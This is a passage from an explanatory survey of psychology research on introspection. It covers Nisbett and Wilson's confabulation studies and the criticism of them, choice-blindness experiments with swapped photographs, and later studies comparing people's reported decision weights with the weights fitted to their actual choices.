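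In another experiment, 90 students watched a short documentary. Some heard a power saw in the hall, and others watched the film out of focus. Neither problem had a detectable effect on how they rated the film. The experimenter then apologised for the conditions and asked whether they had influenced each rating. Of the students who had heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one rating, while 27% of those who had watched the blurred film said the same about the focus.

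Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson's results could reflect demand characteristics, which are cues to the answer the experimenter seems to expect, such as an apology for the noise. Nisbett and Wilson had already accepted that such cues could have contributed to the results with the film and the novel, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The objection therefore weakens these experiments considerably. It doesn't easily explain why an apology produced twice as many complaints about the saw as about the focus, but noise may be a more believable excuse for disliking a film.

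Two other experiments in the paper are harder to explain in this way. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at the same time. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved it within 45 seconds, by tying a weight to one cord and making it swing like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third said his hint had helped. Maier also gave some people a useless hint beforehand by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said this had helped and the swinging cord had not. Nisbett and Wilson warned that people may find spatial reasoning unusually hard to describe. That could explain why Maier's participants failed to mention the real hint, but not why they credited the false one.

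In the other experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed a little between versions, but his face and accent did not, so the students' opinion of his personality must have affected how they judged his face and accent. Students who saw the cold version said the opposite, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. This looks like confabulation, which means sincerely giving a wrong explanation of what caused a choice or feeling.

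### The job-candidate study

These experiments show errors, but they don't show where the mistaken reasons came from. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed a study to find out. It had five steps:

1. Women read a long file about a woman who was applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre.
2. The experimenters varied five features. The file could describe the candidate as attractive, give her an excellent academic record, mention that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mention that she had been in a serious car accident. The experimenters also told some participants that they would meet her. They combined the features in different ways so that they could measure the effect of each one separately.
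3. Participants rated how much they liked the candidate and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed.
4. They then rated how much the features had influenced each of these judgements.
5. Observers, who had not read a file, imagined a person with each feature and answered similar questions, such as "How would that influence how much you would like the person?"

The experimenters measured a feature's actual effect as the average rating from participants who had encountered it minus the average from those who had not. The table shows how closely participants' average reports matched the observers' guesses and the measured effects. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship.

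| Judgement | Match between participants and observers | Match between participants and measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate about what had influenced their judgements of intelligence. But the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between their guesses and the measured effects. Nisbett and Wilson had expected this, because people in the same culture broadly agree about what makes someone seem intelligent. For the other three judgements, participants' reports had little or no relationship to the measured effects, and the observers did about as badly.

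The mistakes that participants shared with observers are the best evidence that participants were relying on shared theories. If participants had any direct access to what influenced their judgments, their reports should have been closer to the measured effects than the observers' guesses were. But the two groups gave similar answers, whether or not those answers were right. The simplest explanation is that both relied on the same general beliefs about what makes people likeable or intelligent, and that these beliefs were accurate only for intelligence.

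The correlations are less precise than they look because each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each feature. With so few pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the low correlations don't rule out moderate accuracy. The agreement with observers is more convincing because it appeared in all four judgements.

Smith and Miller argued that several of the experiments used inappropriate statistical tests, and said their reanalysis of the job-candidate study showed clear evidence of introspective access. One problem with that study is that it compared individuals' reports with group averages. Each participant read only one version of the file, so nobody could measure how much the spilled coffee had influenced any one participant.

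But differences between people can't by themselves explain the inaccurate averages. If the candidate's looks made half the participants like her two points more and the other half two points less, the average effect would be zero. If everyone reported her own reaction correctly, the average report would be zero too.

But an average can hide self-knowledge. If every participant overstated the effect of the coffee by the same amount, the average report would be wrong, but the reports would still correctly show who was affected most. Detecting this requires estimating the effect on each person separately, usually from many choices. Smith and Miller's objection therefore still holds. The study is good evidence that people share mistaken theories about what influences them, but it can't show that individuals know nothing beyond those theories.

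Smith and Miller also complained that no result could prove Nisbett and Wilson wrong. Nisbett and Wilson can explain an inaccurate report by saying that the person lacks access, and an accurate one by saying that the person's theory happened to be right. The comparison with observers only partly answers this complaint, because if participants did better than observers, Nisbett and Wilson could still attribute the difference to private memories.

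Adair and Spinner thought the comparison with observers could not separate different explanations for why participants and observers agreed. For example, both might have been guessing what the experimenter expected. In that case, the participants were not reporting what they had observed in themselves, but it would remain unclear whether they could have.

### What later comparisons settled

In some later studies, participants did better than observers. Newell and Shanks cite three from the 1980s and conclude that people often have access to the mental states behind their behaviour. Peter White, who reviewed this research at the time, called the tests inconclusive and pointed out that an accurate report doesn't show how the person arrived at it. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, a reply to critics, Shanks and Newell accept that people may construct some of the knowledge they report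 only after deciding. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that the debate soon stalled because researchers could not separate all the influences on what participants and observers said. By 2006, Nisbett and Wilson's paper had more than 2,600 citations, but no research programme was continuing its experiments.

Wilson and Nisbett (1978) concluded from four experiments that people's reports may have little value as a guide to what really influenced them. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that people can give sincere, fluent reasons that are wrong. It doesn't show that their reasons are usually wrong, because the experimenters looked for situations in which people would make mistakes. The experimenters were poor at predicting which details would matter, but that doesn't make the situations typical. Nisbett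 and Wilson expected people to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him, for instance, will almost certainly give the correct reason. How often people are wrong in everyday life depends on how many of their choices have such obvious causes, which none of these experiments measured.

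## The swapped-photograph experiments

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group of people had misjudged what influenced them, but seldom that any one person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues, a team at Lund University in Sweden, got round this by changing the outcome of a choice after someone had made it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they handed people a photograph they had just turned down and asked why they had picked it. Most people didn't notice the swap and gave a reason. The team called this "choice blindness", and Johansson and colleagues later presented it as a way to revive the research that had stalled after 1977.

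### How the swap worked

The 120 participants thought they were taking part in a study of facial attractiveness. Each saw 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces. On three of the trials, the experimenter swapped the faces:

1. The experimenter held up two photographs, each with a card hidden behind it that showed the other face.
2. The participant pointed to the face she found more attractive.
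3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original photograph with a sleeve.
4. About two seconds after the faces had gone out of view, the participant picked up the card, which showed the face she had rejected, and explained her choice.

Participants also explained three choices for which the experimenter had not swapped the photographs. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and others took as long as they liked. The faces looked fairly alike in some of the swapped pairs and much less alike in others.

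Two people saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 118 people and 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of the swaps (13%) at once, counting any sign that they thought something had gone wrong. The experimenters then interviewed them, starting with vague questions such as whether anything had seemed odd, and ending by explaining the trick and letting anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped photographs. Even counting correct picks mixed with wrong ones, the total detection rate was no more than 26%.

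People who catch one swap start looking for others, so the team also calculated the rates excluding any swaps after a person's first detection. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues later repeated the experiment, and their paper *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013) gives the original figures for each viewing time.

| Swaps that participants noticed | All swaps | Without swaps after a first detection |
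|---|---|---|
| At once | 13% | 8% |
| At any point | 26% | 20% |
| At any point, with two or five seconds to choose | 20% | 17% |
| At any point, with unlimited time | 36% | 28% |

Participants noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. They also overestimated their ability to notice swaps. Before revealing the trick, the experimenters described an imaginary study in which someone secretly switched the faces. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed the switch.

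### Reasons for choices people had not made

If people normally consult a real reason when they explain a choice, they should struggle to explain one they didn't make. Raters compared explanations of real choices with explanations of swapped ones, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in length, detail, emotion, certainty, laughter or the number of people who could give no reason. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those explanations.

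Some of the explanations were certainly false. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for the dark hair in the photograph he was now holding. Others clearly described the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had liked her smile. He had missed the swap but apparently still remembered what had attracted him. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", would have fitted either woman and may have been the real reason for the original choice.

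Johansson and colleagues considered a radical interpretation, that people confabulate most of their ordinary explanations too. The similarity between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices is a reason to check ordinary explanations, but it isn't evidence that most of them are confabulated. The experiment does show that a listener can't identify a confabulated reason by how detailed or certain it sounds. It can't show how common such reasons are, because after an unswapped choice people are holding the photograph they chose, so nobody can tell whether they are remembering the choice or just describing the photograph.

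The brain-imaging evidence is also ambiguous. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, summarises an unpublished study in which 57 people silently explained their choices in a scanner. Explaining a choice after a missed swap involved more activity in regions used to think about other people's minds. Vogel takes this as support for the view, which Carruthers shares, that people interpret themselves as they interpret others. But on that view, ordinary explanations should rely on interpretation too. The extra activity after a swap would also make sense if people interpret more when they have no memory of a genuine reason for the choice.

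### Why people miss the swap

A participant can miss the swap without any failure of introspection, because to notice it she only has to remember which face she pointed to, not why she liked it. She may never have taken in the face properly, or the new photograph may have replaced her memory of the old one. In an earlier computer version of the task, eye-tracking confirmed that people looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, so they didn't miss the swap simply because they failed to look. In another study, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often later remembered the swapped picture as their own choice, but accepting the swap may have caused this false memory.

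Other participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to object. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that the interviews afterwards ruled this out. The experimenters gave participants every chance to say they had noticed, but people who had kept quiet to avoid awkwardness might have done so again in the interview. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no support for the idea that a tendency to comply with social demands explains the effect in those age groups.

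A better test is to ask people to report swaps. Vogel describes an unpublished online experiment in which 200 people could reject a photograph by pressing a button marked "I actually preferred the other face". Half were warned about the swaps and told to catch them. They still missed 24%, compared with 58% among those who weren't warned. Reluctance to report swaps can't explain why people missed ones they were trying to catch, but either reluctance or vigilance might explain some of the difference between the groups. Unwarned people were less likely to notice a swap if the first one came late, which suggests that they had learned to trust what the computer showed them.

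Perhaps participants didn't care much which stranger they chose. They noticed more swaps when they could take their time, although most of those who had only two seconds said this was long enough to choose. In Vogel's experiment, people who had missed a swap were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected when they saw the same pair again. Someone with almost no preference could easily change her mind. She might also have believed she had chosen that face the first time and inferred that she liked it, as Bem's self-perception theory would predict.

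In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the same approach with moral opinions, which we might expect people to hold more firmly. They gave 160 people a paper survey on a clipboard. As participants turned the page, hidden glue pulled away two of the statements they had rated and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Participants then discussed their answers. 69% failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had expressed minutes before. This suggests that choice blindness isn't limited to trivial choices. But 31% noticed both reversals, and participants may have formed some of their opinions only while filling in the survey.

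### Decoding what people attended to

To test whether weak preferences make people easier to mislead, researchers need to measure a preference's strength before giving any false information. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, attempted something similar with a brain-computer interface, a system that interprets brain activity as it happens. Thirty people looked at a half-transparent face and spiral, one on top of the other, and decided which to concentrate on. The two images grew clearer and fainter in alternation. Electrodes on the scalp picked up this rhythm, and a computer used it to work out which image a person was attending to. During training, when the experimenters told people which image to attend to, the computer was right 78% of the time.

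In the main experiment, participants chose which of two images to attend to. After five seconds, the computer briefly displayed the image it had classified as the attended one or, on a quarter of trials, the other image. Participants then reported which image they had been attending to and how confident they were. They knew the feedback could be false.

Rebouillat and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean a report that agrees with false feedback. Participants didn't give reasons, so this failure differs from inventing an explanation for a choice. But the reports were about what participants had been attending to a moment earlier, which Nisbett and Wilson thought people did know.

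People's reports matched the computer's reading of their attention 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. For the 16 people who also completed trials with no feedback, true feedback improved accuracy and false feedback reduced it.

The experimenters estimated the strength of a person's internal evidence from how much more closely the brain signal followed one image than the other. The stronger this evidence was, the more often people reported correctly, whichever kind of feedback they received. They tended to stick to the right answer when the evidence was strong and steady, even if the computer contradicted them, but were more likely to accept what the computer showed when the evidence was weak or fluctuating.

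False feedback also reversed the usual relationship between confidence and accuracy:

| Feedback | Accuracy when confidence was low | Accuracy when confidence was high |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 80% |
| False | 66% | 46% |

People were most confident in their confabulations when their internal evidence was weak and variable. When it was more consistent, those who still gave the wrong answer were less confident, as though they had partly noticed the conflict. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence with outside cues and rely more on the cues when the internal evidence is unreliable. This would explain another study they describe, in which participants noticed far more swaps when the experimenter seemed incompetent. They also think it explains why choices between familiar brands or political options rarely produce choice blindness. The moral survey is harder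 to explain this way, unless many of its participants had no settled opinion on the statements.

The computer's errors make the confidence result less certain. If it was wrong about a fifth of the time in the main experiment too, about a fifth of the "false" feedback was true. Someone who agreed with that feedback would have been right, and had good reason to be confident, but the experimenters would have counted the answer as a confident confabulation. Such errors could account for part of the reversal in the table, but they can't explain why accuracy was lower after false feedback, because the computer made its reading before it gave any feedback.

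Rebouillat and colleagues checked whether stronger evidence only meant that the computer had decoded people's attention more accurately. In practice trials where they told people what to attend to, the evidence was equally strong whether the computer was right or wrong. This supports their interpretation, but it is surprising, because a decoder would normally make most of its mistakes when the two signals are close.

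People can also use their own movements as evidence of what they chose. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, had 80 participants drag a cursor to the face they preferred. On some trials, the computer forced the cursor off course but switched the faces, so that participants still ended up with the one they wanted. They rejected it 59% of the time, with very high confidence, and were much less likely to choose it again. They seem to have inferred from the cursor's movement that the face was not the one they had chosen. Politeness can't explain the rejections, since participants were objecting to a correct outcome.

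### Interviews and meditation

Petitmengin and colleagues thought that people might know more about their choices than "why" questions bring out. They tested this with a guided interview, in which the interviewer brings a person back to one specific moment, as Hurlburt does in his interviews about everyday experience, and steers them from explaining it to describing it. Thirty students each made 15 choices between faces, with no time limit. For two of the three swaps, the experimenter followed the Lund procedure, handing over the wrong photograph and asking the student to look at it carefully and explain the choice.

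For the remaining swap, the student received the photograph face down and did not turn it over until the end of an interview lasting 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked the student to imagine being back at the moment when the two pictures appeared, hearing the question again and seeing the faces as they had looked then. The interviewer then asked about the choice in small steps. If a student mentioned looking at a woman's eyes, for example, the interviewer might ask whether the student was focusing only on the eyes or could see the whole face. The interviewer never asked why the student had chosen that face.

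| When students noticed the swap | After the guided interview (25 swaps) | After the ordinary question (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 8 | 5 |
| Clearly identified it around the time they learned of the trick | 9 | 4 |
| Identified it later, with weaker signs of having noticed | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 20 (80%) | 16 (33%) |

The 80% detection figure includes many students who said nothing when they turned the photograph over. Only 32% noticed at once, though this was still three times the rate after an ordinary question. Without the weakest detections, the total is 68%, compared with 19% after an ordinary question, so the advantage doesn't depend on generous scoring.

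The large improvement is mainly evidence of better memory. Students had to remember the face to catch the swap, and the interviewer had repeatedly asked them to picture it. They could still remember it half an hour later, which is good evidence against the idea that people never take in the face or forget it within seconds. Petitmengin and colleagues further argue that the interview gives people access to how they made the choice. Students described this at length, in interviews that averaged 2,900 words, compared with 208 for ordinary explanations. One remembered looking at a face as a whole and then zooming in on the mouth. But no independent measure, such as a recording of eye movements, showed whether these descriptions were accurate.

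The timing of the reveal also differed. After an ordinary question, students were already looking at the wrong face when they began to explain, which could have interfered with their memory of the right one. Interviewed students had time to rehearse the original face before seeing the wrong one. They may also have wondered why the experimenter was keeping the photograph face down and spending so long on one choice. The same person performed the swap and conducted the interview, so the interviewer knew the photograph was wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces and found none, but a transcript doesn't record tone of voice or expression. A comparison in which students spent as long trying to remember the face, without a guided interview, would have helped separate these explanations.

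Lachaud, Jacquet and Baratgin (2022), in *Reducing Choice-Blindness?*, point out that the interview did not help students detect swaps on other trials. It seems to have revived the memory of one choice without teaching a general skill. They wondered whether meditation, which also involves practice in directing attention inward, might teach such a skill. They recruited 31 people who had meditated several times a week for at least a year and 35 who had never meditated. Everyone did the task online at home, with 15 pairs of faces and three swaps.

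The meditators noticed 63% of the swaps and the others noticed 38%. Among the meditators, 80% caught at least one, compared with 46% of the others. These differences are large for such small groups, but of two standard criteria for comparing statistical models, one favoured including meditation and the other favoured leaving it out.

Even if the difference is real, meditation may not have caused it. People who take up meditation and keep at it may have been more attentive or introspective to begin with. Lachaud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest following people from before they start meditating. The researchers also gave everyone a questionnaire about mindfulness, the habit of attending to the present moment. The meditators scored higher on average, but people's scores did not predict how many swaps they noticed. Participants reported swaps by typing comments into open boxes, so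 the meditators may just have been more willing to question the experiment. Lachaud and colleagues suggest that meditators might trust an experimenter less readily.

In this study, everyone explained their choice before the wrong face appeared. The non-meditators still noticed only 38% of the swaps, not much more than Petitmengin's students did after an ordinary question. This suggests that the guided interview did more than delay the reveal, but the evidence is weak because the two experiments used different faces and settings. Because the explanations came before the swap, the study can't show whether meditators are less likely to confabulate reasons for a choice they didn't make.

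## Comparing reported reasons with actual choices

In the photograph swaps, people gave false reasons, but mostly for choices they hadn't made. To check the reasons people give for their real choices, researchers need to know what influenced those choices. One way is to have the same person choose many times between options whose features vary. Suppose the woman who turned down the job had chosen between a hundred pairs of jobs and nearly always taken the shorter commute, even for less pay. The commute would then have a large decision weight, a number for how strongly a feature influenced a person's choices. Researchers can calculate this number from her choices alone, then compare it with what she says influenced her.

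Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, made this comparison in five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three studies, 723 people made choices and then reported how they had made them. In the other two, 421 observers watched some of those choices and tried to infer how the people had made them.

### A hundred choices between homes or films

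In two studies, participants chose between hypothetical homes to rent. In a third, they chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. For each choice, a table compared two options on nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic, or a film's plot, dialogue and cinematography. Participants made 100 choices and had to wait seven seconds before each one. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it.

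Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the ones they had considered and named the one they had used most. They also stated their preference for each feature, such as whether they wanted a busy or a quiet street. Finally, they read descriptions of three shortcuts and rated how well each matched what they had done.

The shortcuts matter because two people with the same priorities can make different choices. Someone might give size a weight of 0.9 and the kitchen a weight of 0.5. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while Home B scores 0.3 for size and 0.8 for its kitchen.

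| Method | How it works | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | Multiply each score by its weight and add the results | 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82 | 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67 |
| One feature | Look only at size | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Equal weights | Add the scores as if both features mattered equally | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Better or worse | Give a feature's whole weight to whichever home is better on it | 0.9 | 0.5 |

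She chooses Home B with equal weighting and Home A with the other methods. The better-or-worse shortcut can be combined with either of the other two, which makes six methods in all.

Morris and colleagues fitted a model of each method to each person's choices. The models allow for some inconsistency. If V is the total value of a home, the probability of choosing Home A is 1 / (1 + e^(−k(V_A − V_B))), where k is higher for people who choose more consistently. With full weighing and a k of 4, the woman in the example would choose Home A about 65% of the time. The researchers estimated the weights, between −1 and 1, that best explain all 100 choices, and penalised models that fit well only because they are more flexible. A negative weight means the person avoids the feature.

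Full weighing best described only 40% of participants. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone chose this way, so they may have compared some accurate reports with the wrong weights.

### Scoring a report

The main measure of accuracy was the correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights. An invented example with five features shows how it works. The chooser is the same woman, and the observer is someone who has watched her choose.

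| Feature | Fitted weight | Her report | Observer's guess | Her error | Observer's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Garden | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Storage | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Traffic | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

To calculate her correlation, subtract the column average from each weight:

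- The fitted weights become 0.64, 0.24, −0.16, −0.26 and −0.46.
- Her reports become 0.36, 0.26, −0.04, −0.24 and −0.34.
- Multiplying these in pairs and adding the products gives 0.518.
- The squares of the first set add up to 0.772 and those of the second to 0.372.
- The correlation is 0.518 / √(0.772 × 0.372), or 0.97.

For the observer, the products add up to 0.384 and the squares of the guesses to 0.428, so the correlation is 0.384 / √(0.772 × 0.428), or 0.67. The observer saw that size and the kitchen mattered, but put them in the wrong order and thought she cared about storage.

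In her own report, she understates how much size mattered and doesn't realise that she avoided traffic. Her correlation is still close to 1 because it depends on the pattern of the weights, not their overall level. It helps to look at both measures because halving every number she reported would leave the correlation at 0.97 but raise her average error from 0.16 to 0.21.

### How accurate people were

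| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation without people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average error, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Reported the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, compared with 15% of those choosing films. People who relied on one feature could get a correlation near 1 just by naming it, which is easier than reporting nine different weights. But leaving them out lowers the average correlations only slightly.

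People might also score well by knowing which features they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's three most important features, the average correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. People choosing homes could therefore tell which of the features they used mattered more, while those choosing films were noticeably worse at this.

Comparison with random guessing can overstate how well participants knew their own methods. They were right at least twice as often as the 17% expected from guessing among six methods. But if full weighing was the right answer for 40% of people, giving that answer for everyone would have been right 40% of the time, about as often as the participants were. People who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who had not, which is better evidence that they knew something about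 their own method.

Some people were almost perfectly accurate, and others did worse than chance. The researchers also gave participants questionnaires about how much they reflect on themselves and how well they understand their own minds, along with tests of attention and reasoning. None of these predicted how accurately people described their choices after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. A weak relationship could still exist, because a correlation based on nine features is a noisy measure of one person's accuracy. The questionnaires also covered self-insight in general, so they can't show whether people knew how accurate these particular reports were.

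The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, most of them academics, and asked them to predict the results. The specialists underestimated how well people know what matters to them, expecting a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80 and nobody predicted more, while senior faculty expected 0.32. Their forecast for how often people would correctly name their method of combining these considerations averaged 36%, almost exactly the actual rate.

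### What the observers missed

Each observer went through the 100 choices of one randomly assigned person from the first home study or the film study. The observer looked at each pair for seven seconds, learned which option the person had chosen and clicked on it. Observers then answered the same questions about that person's weights and method. They earned more money for more accurate answers, whereas the choosers had no financial incentive to be accurate.

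The choosers still did better. Their average correlation was 0.80 for homes, compared with about 0.63 for observers. For films, the figures were 0.57 and about 0.32. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to report the right method, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, these people were aware of what had influenced them. Shared beliefs about what people want in a home can't explain the gap between choosers and observers, since observers had those beliefs too. The choosers are also unlikely to have simply worked out their weights from their own choices. The choices contained enough information for the fitted models to do this, but observers found it hard. Choosers may have remembered their own choices better than observers remembered someone else's, but this advantage would have to be large to explain the whole gap.

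It is harder to rule out that people knew their preferences before the study began, like Nisbett and Wilson's man who hated being slapped on the back. Someone who had spent years in a cramped flat could correctly report that size weighed heavily in her choices without having noticed anything about how she made them.

Morris and colleagues offer two findings against this explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films did not report their weights more accurately, and observers from a similar demographic background to the chooser did no better than others. Neither finding is decisive. People can know that they hate small homes without having rented many, and two people of the same age, race and gender can want quite different places to live. It would help to ask people for their weights before they make choices. If those forecasts were as accurate as the later reports, people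 could have given the later reports without noticing anything during the task. The researchers also suggest changing how people choose in a way they would not expect, such as with a subtle visual cue, and testing whether their reports reflect the change.

Even if people learned something by paying attention as they chose, they may have done so by interpreting inner speech, such as the words "too small", as Carruthers would expect. The result therefore counts against the idea that people judge their own choices only from outward behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they have direct access or interpret inner speech.

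### Favourable conditions

The task made accurate reporting easier because participants saw the same nine features a hundred times, and the questions afterwards listed them again. Someone looking for a real home might respond to the smell of the hallway or the manner of the estate agent without thinking of either as a feature. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of influences that are not listed for them.

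The instruction to watch how they were choosing may have helped too. Every chooser received it, so we can't tell from the studies how much they would have noticed without it. Participants also had little reason to hide their preferences from the researchers or from themselves, since wanting a big kitchen isn't embarrassing. An employer choosing between candidates of different races might be less willing to admit what had influenced her, or to look for it.

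Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) argue in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* that making a hundred choices tires people and pushes them towards using one feature, which may not be how they normally decide. This could explain why so many people choosing homes relied on one feature. The concern matters less for the participants who used several features, whose reports were also accurate.

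The fitted weights are estimates based on the assumptions that a person's weights stay the same throughout the task and that each feature counts separately. The second assumption is wrong for someone who cares about a garden only if the street is quiet. When Morris and colleagues simulated choosers with known weights, the fitted weights matched them almost perfectly, but the simulated choices followed the same assumptions. The researchers argue that any mistakes in the models would make people look less accurate than they are. This is true of random error, but error that favoured sensible-looking weights could make people's reports look more accurate.

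The researchers' scoring of the reports may also have helped the choosers. People had reported their weights as ratings, ticks and a single most important feature. The researchers combined these using the same averaging procedure as for the fitted weights, in which the likeliest method counted most. A person who relied on one feature could therefore score well by naming it, even if her ratings suggested several features had mattered. The researchers say that other ways of analysing the weights gave similar results.

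*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) found weaker self-knowledge in choices between schools. Participants made only 14 choices, each between three invented high schools with seven features, such as graduation rate and average rating by parents. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across the studies. Parents of high-school-age children did no better than a general sample.

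These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.80 for homes, because the researchers calculated them across people, separately for each feature. Suppose everyone cares most about graduation rates and says so. Each person's reports could match their fitted weights well, but the correlation across people would be high only if those who cared unusually strongly about graduation rates also reported caring unusually strongly. General knowledge about what people want in a school wouldn't raise that correlation. The school studies therefore suggest that people know less accurately how their priorities differ from other people's than which features matter most to them.

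Some of the disagreement must come from estimating weights from so few choices. To measure this, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated respondents who chose exactly according to the weights that real participants had reported. In the first three studies, the simulated respondents reached average correlations of only 0.77 to 0.79, compared with 0.48 to 0.54 for real participants. The comparison is a little unfair to the real participants, because even a person with perfect self-knowledge sometimes chooses inconsistently, and the simulated respondents never did.

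One feature in the first two studies was the percentage of students from racial or ethnic minorities, which participants may have been reluctant to discuss honestly. But the average correlation was no higher in a later study that replaced this feature. Despite the participants' errors, their stated weights would have led to the same school as their fitted weights in about four out of five decisions.

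### Why the results differ from those of 1977

Nisbett and Wilson mostly tested influences that few people would think of as reasons, such as the position of a pair of stockings. In the home and film studies, every measured influence was a feature that someone might sensibly give as a reason, and participants had to look at it to choose. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about causes like these, so the choosers' high accuracy is compatible with their view. But they did not predict that choosers would be more accurate than observers, and they did not find this in the job-candidate study.

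The newer studies also measured a different kind of accuracy. With 100 choices from each person, Morris and colleagues could estimate that person's own weights instead of relying on group averages. This answers Smith and Miller's objection to the job-candidate study.

Their results don't show that people would notice an influence like the position of the stockings. The researchers excluded anyone who picked the option on the same side more than 80% of the time, and the questions about weights covered only the nine listed features. A participant with a slight preference for the right-hand option could have got a high score without being aware of that preference. People's reports were less accurate in the separate studies of 11 biases, which did ask about such influences. Those studies used different tasks, but their results fit the idea that people are more accurate about the reasons they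 considered than about influences they never thought of as reasons.

### Reasons for a single choice

Decision weights describe what usually matters to someone, but they don't show what determined a particular choice. Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026), in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, addressed this question more directly by asking people what had influenced each choice as they made it.

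In two experiments with 32 people each, participants decided whether the correct colour was red or blue. They saw six coloured squares, each labelled with the probability that it showed the correct colour. A 65% square was therefore more useful than a 50% square, which gave no information. In one of the experiments, some squares were right only 35% or 45% of the time, so participants should have treated them as evidence for the opposite colour. After each choice, participants rated how much the squares with one particular percentage had influenced them, without knowing in advance which percentage they would be asked about.

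The researchers used a model of each person's choices to estimate how much the squares actually influenced them. If the model gave a 90% chance of choosing blue with all six squares, but only 60% without the 65% squares, the estimated influence of those squares was 30 percentage points. People's ratings broadly followed these estimates. They reported more influence when more of the squares agreed with their choice, and this effect was stronger for 65% squares than for 55% squares.

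Participants seemed to notice that they were influenced by information they had no good reason to use. The experimenters had explained that 50% squares were worthless, but people chose as if these squares were right about 60% of the time. They reported more influence when more of these squares matched the colour they chose. This finding goes further than the studies of homes and films, in which every feature was a legitimate reason for a choice.

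But these experiments had no observers. Someone who remembered seeing three blue squares and then choosing blue could infer that the squares had influenced her, and so could an observer. The model also did not fully explain why participants reported so much influence from the 50% squares, so participants may have been partly rating how well the colours matched. In one experiment, people whose choices relied more on the worthless squares also tended to report more influence from them, but the other experiment showed no clear relationship.

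Asking people about influence may have changed how they chose. Ota and colleagues compared people who rated the squares with people who saw the same kinds of squares but did not rate them. Those who gave ratings relied more on the squares they had seen first. This difference might be due to chance, or expecting the question might have made people remember the evidence better.

Most people explain a choice in their own words rather than by assigning numbers to its causes. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, asked 86 people to choose between pairs of monetary lotteries and write down how and why they had chosen. The researchers used language models to look for 47 possible reasons in each answer, such as avoiding a loss or preferring a guaranteed gain. For 95% of choices, the reasons the best model identified pointed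 to the lottery the person had picked.

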